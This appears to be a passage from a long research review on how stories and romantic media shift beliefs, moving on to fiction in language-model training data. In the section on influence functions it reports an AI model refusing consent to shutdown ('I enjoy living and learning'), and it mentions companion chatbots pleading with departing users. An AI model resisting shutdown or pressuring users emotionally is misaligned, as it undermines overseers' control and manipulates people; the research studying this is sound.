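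*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) found effects of similar size in randomised experiments with films, television and radio, covering 77 comparisons and 24,380 people. Programmes made purely to entertain were not reliably less persuasive than those made to educate, which makes the results more relevant to ordinary fiction. But 50 of the 63 comparisons between a story and a control group concerned health or prejudice, so the averages may not hold for beliefs about love.

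A harder test compares a story with a plain message, such as a brochure. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, combined 14 studies that made this comparison and tested people both immediately and later. Stories were slightly more persuasive overall, with a d of 0.14 immediately and 0.16 later. They had an advantage on attitudes and intentions, but not reliably on beliefs.

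van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues (2014), in *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model*, pooled 132 effect sizes from 76 articles on what goes with transportation. Their figures for its consequences describe how more transported people differ from less transported ones, so they can't serve as estimates of what a story does to the average reader.

| Analysis | Comparison | Beliefs | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
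|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard | Exposure to a story (r) | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Story or control (standard deviations) | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Oschatz and Marker | Story or plain message, at once (d) | 0.02 (not reliable) | 0.17 | 0.16 | – |
| Oschatz and Marker | Story or plain message, later (d) | 0.11 (not reliable) | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
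| van Laer and colleagues | More or less transportation (r) | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.31 | – |

The first two rows are good evidence that stories can change beliefs, although unpublished null results may have made the averages somewhat too high. The evidence that stories do this better than other messages is weaker. Rahmani and colleagues also compared stories with plain messages in 14 experiments and found no statistically significant advantage for stories on any outcome. They suggest that the main strength of stories may be that people choose to spend time with them.

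The weak result for beliefs may come from what the researchers counted as a belief. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, another meta-analysis, links beliefs and attitudes mainly to thinking, and intentions more to feeling. It proposes that statistics therefore suit beliefs and attitudes, while stories suit intentions. That would explain why stories had no advantage on beliefs, but not why Oschatz and Marker found that they had one on attitudes.

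The pooled results don't settle whether fiction persuades less than true stories. Braddock and Dillard got mixed results. In Oschatz and Marker's delayed tests, the advantage over plain messages was 0.08 for fiction and 0.11 for true stories, and only the figure for true stories was reliably above zero. But the two figures are close, and only four of their studies used stories known to be true. The evidence on print is also inconsistent. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, which pooled 25 studies, found a reliable effect for audio and video but none for print, while the average in Oschatz and Marker's immediate tests was higher for print.

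They also do not show a general sleeper effect, in which a story's influence grows over time. Rahmani and colleagues found effects of similar size immediately and after a delay. Oschatz and Marker found that stories kept their advantage over plain messages but did not increase it. Neither result rules out a sleeper effect for false facts, which Appel and Richter studied.

### Whether absorption causes the change

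Random assignment in these experiments can show that a story changed people's beliefs, but not that absorption was the reason, because researchers usually measure absorption after the reading instead of assigning it. A student who already thinks malls are dangerous may find "Murder at the Mall" more gripping. The student would then score high on both absorption and story-consistent belief, even though the story hadn't changed what they believed.

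Readers' backgrounds do affect how absorbed they become in a story. In Melanie Green's *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (2004), 152 students read about a gay man going to his college fraternity reunion. Those who knew fraternity life or were close to someone gay were more transported. Van Laer and colleagues found the same pattern across studies, with a correlation of 0.21 between transportation and familiarity with a story's topic or genre. Familiarity is different from agreement, though the two may often go together.

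Green and Brock tested the objection directly by asking 50 students about their beliefs five to nine weeks before giving them the murder story. Earlier beliefs did not predict who became transported, and the more transported students changed their views more on psychiatric patients and on whether the world is just. This is the right kind of test, but with only 50 people it could have missed a modest influence of prior belief.

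A stronger reply is to change how absorbed readers are, but this proved difficult. Telling students to immerse themselves in the murder story like an actor preparing for a role barely raised their absorption scores. Some students told to look for words too hard for a ten-year-old reported getting caught up in the story and forgetting to look.

The word search worked better with "Two Were Left", a less gripping story, lowering the average transportation score from 64 to 59. On a seven-point scale of belief in loyalty and friendship, students who read normally averaged 4.86, those who searched for hard words 4.65, and a control group that had not read the story 4.50. Searching for words removed more than half of the story's effect.

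This is the best evidence in these experiments that absorption matters, but the word search may have done more than reduce absorption. Students who did the word search remembered the story slightly less well. When Green and Brock adjusted for scores on a short plot quiz, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant, though it remained significant when they adjusted for another measure of comprehension. The five-point drop in transportation also seems small for such a large drop in the story's effect on beliefs.

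Another problem is that the questionnaire includes the statement "The events in the narrative have changed my life", which is close to asking whether the story had an effect. People also usually rate their absorption and their beliefs in the same sitting, so a good mood or a habit of agreeing can raise both. Van Laer and colleagues suspected that this had inflated some of their figures. An earlier analysis, *Effects of Narrative Transportation on Persuasion* (van Laer, de Ruyter and Wetzels, 2012), put the correlation between transportation and attitudes at 0.11, a quarter of the later 0.44. The two analyses used different rules for including and coding studies, and the estimate evidently depends heavily on those rules.

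Oschatz and Marker estimated how much of stories' persuasive advantage over plain messages comes from transportation, or absorption in the story. Stories transported people more than plain messages did, and people who were more transported were slightly more persuaded. Multiplying the two links (0.21 × 0.05) gives an indirect effect of about 0.01, less than a tenth of the total advantage. In the delayed tests, the link from transportation to persuasion was no longer reliable. The estimate is rough because few studies had measured transportation.

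## How large the effects on people are and whether fiction causes them

Stories shift people's beliefs a little on average, whether or not absorption is the reason. Surveys of long-term exposure find an even smaller association, with a pooled correlation of 0.107 across five decades of cultivation research. Whether that correlation matters depends on how large a difference it represents in practice and how much of it is caused by viewing.

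### What a correlation of 0.107 amounts to

Squared, 0.107 comes to about 1.1% of the variation in belief, assuming a roughly straight-line relationship.

The usual formula for turning r into d is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.214 / 0.994 ≈ 0.22

The 0.22 figure assumes two groups of equal size, with beliefs spread equally widely in each, but viewing is a matter of degree. If viewing and belief both follow a bell curve and researchers split people at the median amount of viewing, the two halves differ in belief by only about 0.17. The 0.22 is then roughly the gap in belief between people one standard deviation above average in viewing and people one standard deviation below.

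If exactly half of 200 people, 100 heavy viewers and 100 light viewers, believe in soul mates, a correlation of 0.107 means that about 55 of the heavy viewers and 45 of the light viewers believe in them. This calculation treats viewing and belief as yes-or-no variables. If both instead follow bell curves and are split at the median, the numbers are closer to 53 and 47.

The correlation would be 0.107 whether viewing caused all of the difference or none of it. Turning the light viewers into heavy ones would add somewhere between 7 and 10 believers in the first case and nobody in the second.

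### The dispute over small effects

The sociologist Paul Hirsch made the best-known attack on cultivation research in 1980, when he reanalysed the national survey data that Gerbner's group had used. The group had mostly adjusted for one factor at a time, such as age or education. When Hirsch adjusted for several together, most of the relationships shrank to almost nothing. He also found that people who watched no television often gave more fearful answers than light viewers, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

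A little confounding can produce a correlation this small. If a third factor, such as loneliness, correlated at 0.33 with both viewing and the belief, it alone would account for the whole pooled figure of 0.11 (0.33 × 0.33 ≈ 0.11).

Measurement is another weakness. *Cultivation Theory and Research* (Potter, 1994) presents the theory's central proposition as a prediction about viewers who *say* they watch more television. Random errors in what people report make the measured correlation too low. If the measures of viewing and belief each had a reliability of 0.7 (where 1 is perfect), a true correlation of 0.15 would appear as about 0.105. But a habit of agreeing with questionnaire statements regardless of their content makes the correlation too high. Some of this inflation is likely, because the pooled cultivation research found larger effects in questionnaires than in data from other methods.

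The psychologist Christopher Ferguson argues more broadly that researchers on media effects can choose among many outcomes, adjustments and subgroups, and that in a large survey nearly everything correlates slightly with everything else. An r of about 0.1 may be hard to distinguish from these background correlations.

Defenders of small effects think that the percentage of variation explained is a misleading measure. The psychologists David Funder and Daniel Ozer point out that the correlation between taking an antihistamine and relief from a runny nose is about 0.11, and people still buy antihistamines. Effects of this size are also typical in persuasion research, where the median of 206 pooled effects was 0.11. The comparison with medicine is limited, though, because the antihistamine figure comes from trials that assigned the drug at random.

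Funder and Ozer, and later Friedrich Götz and colleagues, also argue that small effects accumulate. One film may do little, but people watch hundreds. This is plausible for the effect of a single film. Testing it would require measuring the same people repeatedly to see whether each film adds to the last or the effect fades within days. The argument is weaker for the figure of 0.107, which compares people with long-standing viewing habits and so already includes most of any accumulation. Multiplying it by years of viewing would count the same exposure twice.

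Another defence is that a small shift can matter across a whole population. Gerbner's group compared cultivation to a change of a few degrees in average temperature, which can bring on an ice age. Suppose 2.3% of people hold some belief strongly enough to damage their relationships. If everyone's belief strengthened by 0.22 standard deviations, that share would rise to about 3.7%, or 14,000 more people in every million. The argument still needs evidence that viewing causes the shift, that it moves people near the damaging level as well as those in the middle, and that reaching that level changes how they behave.

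Michael Morgan and James Shanahan, who continued Gerbner's work, add that light viewers also live in a culture full of television, so comparing them with heavy viewers may underestimate television's full influence. They could be right, but showing it would require a comparison with people who grew up largely outside that culture.

### Who chooses romantic stories

An experiment with 358 undergraduates supports the suspicion that romantics seek out romantic films. Students who already held stronger romantic beliefs got more enjoyment from a film that upheld those beliefs. People generally watch more of what they enjoy, so viewing and belief would correlate somewhat even if the films had no influence.

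People's choice of films and songs also depends on how their own relationships are going. Kretz (2020), in *Who Feels All the Feels?*, describes research in which people who were unhappy in their romantic lives tended to avoid happy romantic films and choose songs lamenting love. She attributes this to social comparison, since a contented person can watch a perfect couple and feel hopeful, while a lonely one may only feel worse off. A survey of romance viewers will therefore tend to include a higher share of contented people than a survey of the general population.

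Following the same people over time helps to separate the influence of media on them from their choice of what to watch. For *It Works Both Ways*, Amy Bleakley and colleagues surveyed adolescents aged 14 to 16 more than once and found that exposure to sexual content in the media predicted later sexual behaviour, and that sexual behaviour also predicted later exposure. In *The Relationship Between Sexual Content on Mass Media and Social Media*, Vandenbosch, van Oosten and Peter found that, among 1,765 teenagers, those who watched more sexual reality television went on to post more sexual images of themselves, and those who posted such images went on to watch more of the shows.

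Both studies asked about behaviour, which research on romance rarely does, but they relied on the teenagers' own reports, and neither focused on love stories. If romance works the same way, a correlation from a single survey combines two effects, and viewing has less influence than the correlation suggests.

A loop of this kind may also explain the results of *Reality Television Shows Focusing on Sexual Relationships* (Schaffer, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which repeated an earlier American study with 686 Canadian students. Students who had watched a reality show about sexual relationships in the past year were more likely to report a one-night stand in the same year (r = 0.19). Permissive attitudes towards casual sex could lead to both, but they explain only about a quarter of the link, because their correlations with watching the shows (0.12) and with one-night stands (0.40) multiply to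 about 0.05.

The hours students spent watching reality television had almost no correlation with one-night stands (r = 0.05). Schaffer and colleagues count this against a direct effect, because if there were one, more viewing should go with more of the behaviour. However, this is a rough test because the question about hours covered all kinds of reality television.

### Experiments with romantic films

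Random assignment removes the problem that people choose what they watch. Driesmans, Vandenbosch and Eggermont (2016), in *True Love Lasts Forever*, tested 88 Belgian girls aged 11 to 14 at their youth clubs. Four clubs watched *High School Musical*, in which two pupils from different cliques fall for each other. Three clubs watched *Over the Hedge*, a cartoon about animals looking for food. Straight afterwards, in what they thought was a separate study, the girls filled in the 15-item scale of romantic belief that Hefner and Wilson had used with students.

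Overall, the girls who had seen the romance were not reliably more romantic. A difference appeared only among girls who felt a strong bond with their favourite character, such as feeling that the character was like a friend. In the romance group, girls with a strong bond scored 3.19 on the five-point scale, and girls with a weak bond scored 2.77. The film also affected the younger girls but not the older ones.

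These results suggest who might be most open to a film's influence, but they are fragile. The researchers assigned whole clubs to a film, so the study had seven independent units, and girls who belong to the same club and watch a film together tend to resemble each other. Treating them as 88 independent people makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. The girls also rated their bond with the character after the film, so those who were already romantic may have bonded more easily with the leads of a love story.

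The lack of an overall effect isn't strong evidence that the film did nothing. Even if the 88 girls' results had been statistically independent, the experiment would have had only about a 17% chance of detecting a true effect of d = 0.22. It would have needed about 680 girls for an 80% chance.

Not all larger experiments had results consistent with it. The one with 358 undergraduates measured romantic beliefs before and after viewing, and found that films upholding romantic ideals strengthened those beliefs. This is more direct evidence of cause than any of the surveys, but it shows a change just after viewing, when the film is still fresh in people's minds. Driesmans and colleagues likewise describe what they measured as priming, in which a film brings ideas about love to mind and people then agree with them more readily, an effect that might be gone by the following week.

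Kretz (2015), in *Romantic Relationships in Movies and Television*, showed each of 306 American adults with partners a three-minute clip of either devotion in a romantic film (*50 First Dates* or *The Notebook*) or friction in a television series (*The Big Bang Theory* or *Grey's Anatomy*). Neither the medium nor the genre made a reliable difference to how people then rated their own relationships.

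Kretz did find indirect effects through emotion. The film clips left people feeling more romantic and hopeful, the comedies left them more amused, and people who felt these things rated their relationships slightly higher. Sadness, anxiety and envy had no reliable link with the ratings. Kretz adjusted for how satisfied people had been beforehand, but she randomly assigned only the clips, not the feelings, so the link between feelings and ratings is still a correlation. Every clip featured a couple, so the experiment can compare different portrayals of love but can't show their effects relative to no love story.

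The same film can also have opposite effects on different people. Kretz describes an experiment by Bjarne Holmes and Kimberly Johnson in which students watched either a romantic comedy or a film with no relationship theme. After the comedy, students with partners rated their relationships higher, while single students rated a past relationship lower. Averaging the two groups could make a film with real effects appear to have none.

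Hardly any of these experiments measured what people did. In one that came closer, which Kretz also describes, couples watched romantic films and talked about them afterwards. This kept couples together as well as more intensive programmes did. But the conversations may have caused the effect, so the experiment doesn't show that watching romantic films alone prevents divorce.

### Following viewers for months and years

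Few long-term studies have examined romantic beliefs. A three-year panel of 498 adolescents tracked how often they watched romantic reality shows. Viewing did not predict stereotypical attitudes to romance, but it did predict that a year later girls talked more with friends about sex and boys gave higher estimates of how sexually active their peers were. The boys' result resembles the original cultivation findings, in which heavy viewers overestimated how common something was.

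The longest follow-up is in *A Longitudinal Investigation of Television Viewing in Adolescence and Sexual Perfectionism*, by Vangeel, Vandenbosch and colleagues. For three years from 2002, Belgian pupils reported how often they watched sitcoms, such as *Friends*, and youth dramas, such as *Dawson's Creek*. Thirteen years after the last survey, the researchers asked them about sexual perfectionism, the belief that sex in a good relationship should always be free of problems. A year later, they asked how satisfied the former pupils were with their relationships.

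Adults who had watched more sitcoms as teenagers expected more perfection, and those who had watched more youth dramas expected less. The researchers had predicted both results, because sitcoms tend to treat sex as simple, while youth dramas pay more attention to its difficulties. Wanting to learn about dating from television made no difference to either link between viewing and perfectionism. Perfectionism predicted lower satisfaction.

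There are several reasons to doubt that this study shows a script lasting from *Friends* to a marriage 15 years later. The analysis includes only 161 of the 2,270 pupils who first took part. Neither genre had a reliable simple correlation with perfectionism, and the links appeared only when the same model included both genres and total viewing. Teenagers who watch a lot of one genre often watch a lot of the other, so opposite influences may cancel out until the analysis separates them. But such results can also change when researchers add or drop a variable. Nobody measured perfectionism in 2002, so the teenagers who preferred sitcoms may already have had different expectations.

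The outcomes were again beliefs and ratings of satisfaction. Total television viewing predicted more perfectionism but also more satisfaction. The researchers had not expected the link with satisfaction and could not easily explain it.

### Small samples and missing studies

Small experiments can exaggerate an effect as well as miss it. With two groups about the size of those in the Belgian experiment, a difference must reach about d = 0.42 to be statistically significant. Suppose many teams ran that experiment, the true effect was 0.22, and journals published only the significant results in the expected direction. Every published effect would be at least about 0.42, nearly twice the true effect, and combining them in a meta-analysis would give a very precise but inflated estimate.

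In the pooled cultivation research, effects were larger in smaller samples, which is one symptom of this problem. Experiments on persuasion by stories could have it too. The 37 studies of beliefs that Braddock and Dillard pooled averaged about 200 participants. A study of that size has about a two-in-three chance of detecting the pooled studies' average correlation of 0.17, and about a one-in-three chance of detecting a correlation of 0.107.

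*Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (Sun, Li and Wang, 2025) used individual effect sizes from 17 meta-analyses published between 1997 and 2023 to examine the statistical power of the original studies. The pooled averages also vary a good deal. In *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, the pooled correlation was only 0.063, about a third of the figures that Braddock and Dillard found for beliefs and attitudes.

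Research on reading fiction allows a rare comparison of experiments with correlational studies, and of published work with unpublished. *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered meta-analyses. One covered 70 experiments that assigned people to read fiction or do something else. The other covered 114 studies, with 30,503 participants, that related lifetime exposure to fiction to abilities such as empathy, vocabulary and reasoning.

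Lifetime exposure had a correlation of 0.16 with these abilities, equivalent to a d of about 0.32. The experiments found an average effect of 0.14, less than half as large. Part of the gap may arise because the correlation reflects years of reading, while the experiments used a single text, often of a few thousand words. The two analyses also covered slightly different outcomes. But people with large vocabularies probably also read more novels, which would raise the correlation even if reading had no effect. Wimmer and colleagues leave the question of cause open.

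Published studies of lifetime exposure reported larger correlations than unpublished ones, as one would expect if weak results tend to go unpublished. The experiments showed weaker evidence of publication bias. Their published results leaned towards large effects, but not reliably, and the pattern of significant results suggested that at least some of the effect was real. Self-report did not inflate the correlations, which averaged 0.19 when neither reading nor ability was self-reported and 0.13 when one of them was.

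The experiments found reliable benefits only for empathy and for working out what other people are thinking. Effects on knowledge, moral thinking and judgements of other social groups were not reliably different from zero. Very little of this research concerns expectations about love, so it is better evidence of how far correlations can exceed experimental effects than of anything about romance.

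### A fair prior for relational expectations

A new claim that fiction forms people's relational expectations is probably true to a small degree. Randomised experiments show that stories can shift stated beliefs, typically by up to about a third of a standard deviation soon after exposure. For years of viewing, the pooled correlation corresponds to a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations between heavy and light viewers. Some of that gap must exist because people choose what they watch and because other factors affect both their viewing and their beliefs. Nobody knows how much, but if it were half, viewing would cause a gap of about 0.1 standard deviations.

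Habitual viewing may have no effect on a given belief, and a claimed gap above 0.3 should need unusually good evidence, such as a large randomised study with a follow-up months later. Larger effects would be less surprising in young viewers who feel close to the characters, although the evidence for that comes mostly from a single small experiment. Beliefs should usually shift towards what the genre shows, except among people who compare their own lives with the story and are disappointed.

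The prior for an effect on behaviour should be lower and much less certain. Most romance studies measure only what people say they believe or how they rate their relationships, and the best evidence of influence on behaviour comes from teenagers' own reports about sex. Someone who agrees a little more strongly that love conquers all may still argue, apologise and end relationships just as they did before.

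## What fiction is in training data and what a model learns from predicting it

Anyone who has a language model's training files can in principle count the love stories in them, whereas a survey of romance viewers has to rely on what people remember watching. Hardly anyone has done this count, and few people outside the companies that train the models have the files.

### How much fiction the known corpora hold

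BookCorpus, the best-documented collection and one of the oldest, consists of free e-books that researchers in Toronto and at MIT downloaded in the mid-2010s from Smashwords, a site for self-published authors. OpenAI trained the first GPT on it, and Google combined it with Wikipedia to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) examined the files and found that only 7,185 of the 11,038 books were distinct.

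Romance was the largest genre, with 26.1% of the files, followed by fantasy with 13.6%. Vampire books had a separate folder, with 5.4%. In 2021, romance made up 16.0% of all books listed on Smashwords. Romance was probably even more overrepresented than these figures show, because most of the duplicates seem to be the same book filed under several genres. If so, about 40% of the distinct books (2,880 of 7,185) carried the romance label.

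Bandy and Vincent point out that romance is especially lucrative for self-published authors. That would explain why Smashwords has so much of it, but not why BookCorpus has an even higher share. They also worry about the romances' content, citing a novel tagged "alpha male" and "submissive female".

Researchers still use BookCorpus. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes further training on 150 books, some from BookCorpus. The books are evenly balanced by genre, which removes BookCorpus's surplus of romance.

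Later book collections are much larger. *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* (Elkins, 2026) describes Books3, a set of 183,000 pirated books that Meta used to train its Llama models. By some estimates, about a third of it is fiction, ranging from work by Nobel Prize winners to self-published erotica. Two book collections, whose contents OpenAI has not disclosed, made up 16% of the training data for GPT-3. If a third of those books were also fiction, fiction would account for about 5% of that data.

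Most training text now comes from the web, where the amount of fiction is harder to determine. Recent collections of trillions of tokens come with no summary of their contents, according to *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025). Wettig and colleagues built programs that sort web pages by topic and format. The format "Creative Writing" includes short stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics. The topic "Literature" covers literary criticism and other humanities, while a novel excerpt about a first date would go under the topic "Social Life".

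One of the few published figures for fiction's share of training data comes from *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026), which reports that about 33 million of the 3.89 billion pretraining documents for OLMo 3, an open model, are labeled "Literature". That is 0.8%. If the label follows the scheme described above, it includes essays about novels and leaves out many love stories, so the true share of fiction could be much higher or lower.

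Fan fiction is easier to find in OLMo 3's post-training data. Hamilton and Mimno identified 78,958 stories there, whose main topics included fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons. About three-quarters of the stories came from logs of people using ChatGPT, so a chatbot probably wrote much of this fan fiction at a user's request.

The leading AI laboratories do not publish how much of their training data is fiction. Beguš (2023), in *Experimental narratives*, looked for indirect evidence by hiding a character's name in a short passage and asking GPT models to supply it. The models seemed to have learned every film and television script she tried, including *Pretty Woman* and *Her*. But a model could learn such details partly from quotations and reviews, and the test can't measure how much fiction the training data contained.

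### What predicting a love story teaches

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token, so a love story teaches it whatever makes that prediction easier. Often this is just grammar or vocabulary, but sometimes it is a feeling that nobody in the story has mentioned. Here is an invented example:

> Nora told Daniel that she had taken the job in Oslo. "That's wonderful," he said, and went on wiping a table that was already clean. "You could visit," she said. He …

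Daniel's words suggest that he will now smile or ask about flights, but the wiping suggests that he doesn't want her to go, which makes "didn't look up" more likely. A model that has learned to use only the cheerful words might give "didn't" a probability of 0.05, while one that has also learned what the wiping suggests might give it 0.3. The first model's loss on that token would be 3.00 and the second's 1.20, so training favours whatever produced the second prediction.

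The model could predict this equally well without a concept of heartbreak, using only a loose association between pointless housework and unhappy answers. But that association would fail in another novel where the man lets his phone ring instead. To predict well across thousands of novels, a model needs some way to track who wants what from whom, and which characters know it.

A model also has to learn what usually happens next in a story. Elkins points out that romance readers know from the start that the couple will come together, but can't see how two such incompatible people will get there. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth's dislike of Darcy makes a marriage seem improbable until his letter changes what she believes about him. Learning that romances end happily would help a model predict the last chapter, but for most of the book it has to predict how one obstacle gives way to the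 next.

### What novels added to BERT

Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, measured what a model gains from training on novels. They used BERT, which learns to fill in a hidden word from the text on both sides of it, and trained two versions on two billion words each. They trained one only on Wikipedia articles and replaced a quarter of that text with novels from Smashwords for the other. They then tested both versions on articles and novels that were in neither training set.

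| Training text | Hidden words guessed in Wikipedia | Hidden words guessed in novels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 65% | 54% |
| Wikipedia and novels | 63% | 66% |

Each version did better on the kind of text it had mostly been trained on. On novels, the gain was about one bit per word, so the typical probability given to the correct word roughly doubled, from about 9% to 19%.

Even on Wikipedia articles, the version trained on novels was consistently better at predicting a couple of dozen words, including "you", "she", "him", "know", "want", "asks" and "could". It was worse at personal names, such as Michelle. To predict a pronoun, a model has to connect it with somebody already in the text, and novels seem to give more practice at this than encyclopedia articles do.

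Roland and So also looked for the passages from novels where the extra training had helped most, and took one from each of 50 authors. All 50 had more than one character, and nearly all came at a turning point or a climax. In one, from Christina Tetreault's romance *The Courage to Love*, a woman in a hospital bed tells a man to go home and rest. He clenches his jaw, which she takes as a sign that he wants to argue, but then he says "Fine" and promises to return with dinner. Popular fiction often explains a gesture alongside it, as this passage does, which could be how a model learns to interpret gestures that nobody explains.

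The question in the study's introduction is how fiction compares with newspapers, Reddit and Wikipedia, but the experiments compare it only with Wikipedia. Wikipedia has little dialogue, so Reddit posts might have taught BERT many of the same words as novels did. BERT is also small by current standards and doesn't hold conversations. The experiments are good evidence that novels teach a model to follow people through a scene, but they can't show that only novels do.

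### Who counts as a couple

*On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction* (Sancheti, An and Rudinger, 2024) tested whether chat models can recognise a romance from dialogue. The researchers gave three models conversations from film scripts and asked them to choose the speakers' relationship from 13 types, of which lovers, spouses and courting couples counted as romantic. When the researchers replaced the names with "X" and "Y", the smaller of two Llama 2 models recognised 69% of the romantic conversations. The larger one recognised only 30%, and a model from Mistral recognised 20%.

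The researchers then replaced the speakers' first names and left the dialogue largely unchanged. The models were less likely to call a conversation romantic when both names were the same gender, and for the smaller Llama model, two male names lowered the rate most. Swapping the man's and the woman's names made little difference, so the drop didn't come from putting a man's name on lines written for a woman.

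Names common among Asian Americans also lowered the rate, but this may be largely another effect of gender. The researchers could predict gender from the smaller Llama model's internal representations of names almost perfectly for White names and 96% of the time for Black names. For Asian names, they did no better than always guessing the more common gender. If the model relies on a couple being a man and a woman, it will miss couples whose genders it can't identify. Sancheti and colleagues found no strong evidence of a bias against interracial couples.

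The test set had no romantic dialogue between characters of the same gender, so all the original conversations were between a man and a woman. The study therefore didn't measure how well the models recognise real conversations between same-sex partners. The gap suggests that film scripts rarely show such couples, and a model that learned from similar scripts would make better predictions by assuming that a couple is a man and a woman. But these models also learned from news, forums and post-training, any of which could have contributed to the bias.

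### Tracing a reply to its sources

None of this identifies the particular texts that taught a model something. The direct way to do that would be to retrain the model without each document in turn, which is far too expensive. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the answer without retraining:

influence of z on f ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is a training document, L is the model's loss on it, θ is the model's parameters, and f is the log-probability of the reply that researchers want to explain. The last term, ∇L, describes how training on the document changes the parameters, with a minus sign because training moves them to lower the loss. H⁻¹ adjusts that change for how sensitive the loss on the rest of the data is to it. The first term, ∇f, converts the change in the parameters into a change in the reply's log-probability. A positive result means that giving the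 document more weight in training should make the reply more likely.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one example, a user told an early Anthropic assistant that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. The assistant refused, and its reply included "I enjoy living and learning".

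For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene in which Hal, the ship's computer in the *Space Odyssey* novels, seems lonely and pleads with the departing crew to stay. The next was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. Hal pleads during a farewell, much as the companion chatbots did in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, although nobody has traced the chatbots' pleas to their sources. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages, including one about Anglican bishops in the American colonies, mostly just shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply.

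Grosse and colleagues found no passage that the assistant had copied its answer from. When they tried the method on famous texts, such as the Gettysburg Address, it found the exact words in the training data, so it would probably have detected obvious copying. They concluded that the model was imitating characters' behavior at a fairly abstract level. They took this as weak evidence against a more worrying explanation, that the reply came from planning for survival.

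The order of information in a text also affected its estimated influence. Grosse and colleagues tested this with the invented fact that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. A training sentence that put the country before the name made the model more likely to complete the sentence correctly, but the reverse order had much less influence. If the same is true of longer sequences, a model would learn from a novel to plead after a goodbye mainly through scenes where the plea follows the goodbye.

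These results are estimates, and the researchers searched only a fraction of the training data, so they may have missed more influential passages. They also calculated influence using pretrained models, though the reply came from an assistant that had been trained further. Earlier research found that influence functions are often poor predictors of the results of retraining, and Grosse and colleagues' version approximates only small changes around the finished model. The Hal scene is therefore a plausible partial source of the reply, but nobody has shown that removing it would change the reply.

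### Where models depart from their reading

If models simply reproduced the fiction in their training data, the stories they write would have the same common features. Beguš tested something close to this. In 2019, she asked 250 people to continue a story in which a human falls in love with an artificial human. In 2023, she gave the same prompts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and collected 40 stories from each.

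Same-sex love appeared in 10 of GPT-4's stories, or 25%, compared with 7.3% of people's and none of GPT-3.5's. Such couples are very rare in published fiction on this theme, which goes back to Ovid's tale of Pygmalion and his statue. Beguš attributes the change to OpenAI's later training. She told Jason Pohl of UC Berkeley that developers' choices at that stage can override the values in the training data.

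Forty stories is a small sample, and eight of the ten came from just one of her two prompts, the one with three characters. GPT-4 also cast men and women more evenly than people did, which would by itself produce more same-sex couples. If genders were assigned by coin toss, half of all couples would be same-sex. Even so, the source fiction can't easily explain the result. The result also contrasts with those for the Llama and Mistral models, which were slow to recognise same-sex couples. These are different models, but the comparison suggests that a bias in recognising relationships needn't appear in the stories a model writes.

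Romance can also be nearly absent from a model's stories. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had GPT-4o-mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. In most of them, somebody who lives in or returns to a small town solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition, often with a festival. Rettberg and Wigers compare this plot to a Hallmark film, but the stories contain hardly any romance. Their prompt asked for a "potential" American or Norwegian story, for example, which may have favoured folklore over romance. Even so, training on many romances evidently doesn't make a model write one whenever the prompt allows it.

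Hamilton and Mimno's study is the most direct test because they could search one model's training data. They asked four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, for 20,000 stories with requests as simple as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words, mostly names and professions, appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Slightly over half had a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias. The table shows how often two of the words occurred per million words of text.

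| Text | "Elias" | "lighthouse" |
|---|---|---|
| The models' stories | 2,428 | 3,005 |
| Contemporary novels | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's post-training data | 52.7 | 10.1 |

OLMo 3's post-training data had the most stories of this kind, but only 3,053 of its 78,958 stories contained any of the 11 words. The proportion rose from 3.0% in fine-tuning to 8.0% in the next stage, which trains the model on preferences between replies, and to 10.9% in reinforcement learning. All three percentages are far below 88.3%, so something in training must have greatly amplified a small part of the data. Hamilton and Mimno could trace this only for OLMo 3, since the other three companies' data isn't public.

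*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) found a similar narrowing of plots. It compared stories from ten models with stories people wrote on Reddit, and the models' stories were consistently more alike. The most advanced models tended towards a generic narrative that was close to individual human stories but lacked the variety of the whole collection. A model's plot can therefore be typical of the stories in its training data even when details such as the lighthouse and the name Elias are not.

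This is a problem for how cultivation research measures exposure. Someone who counted what recurs in a model's training text, as Gerbner's coders did with television, would have predicted very few lighthouses in its output. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that post-training steers models towards whatever seems safest and away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both of which are common in the stories OLMo 3 learned from. Post-training could also make models less likely to write love stories, especially explicit ones, but nobody has tested that.

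## How training data forms the character an assistant plays

A pretrained model can continue almost any text, so it can write a jealous husband as readily as the wife who leaves him. A chatbot, however, mostly speaks as one character. Marks and colleagues describe how a prompt alone can make a pretrained model do the same. One group of researchers gave a pretrained model fourteen conversations in which an assistant had been helpful, followed by a new question. The most likely continuation was another helpful answer. Post-training makes helpful answers the default even without the sample conversations.

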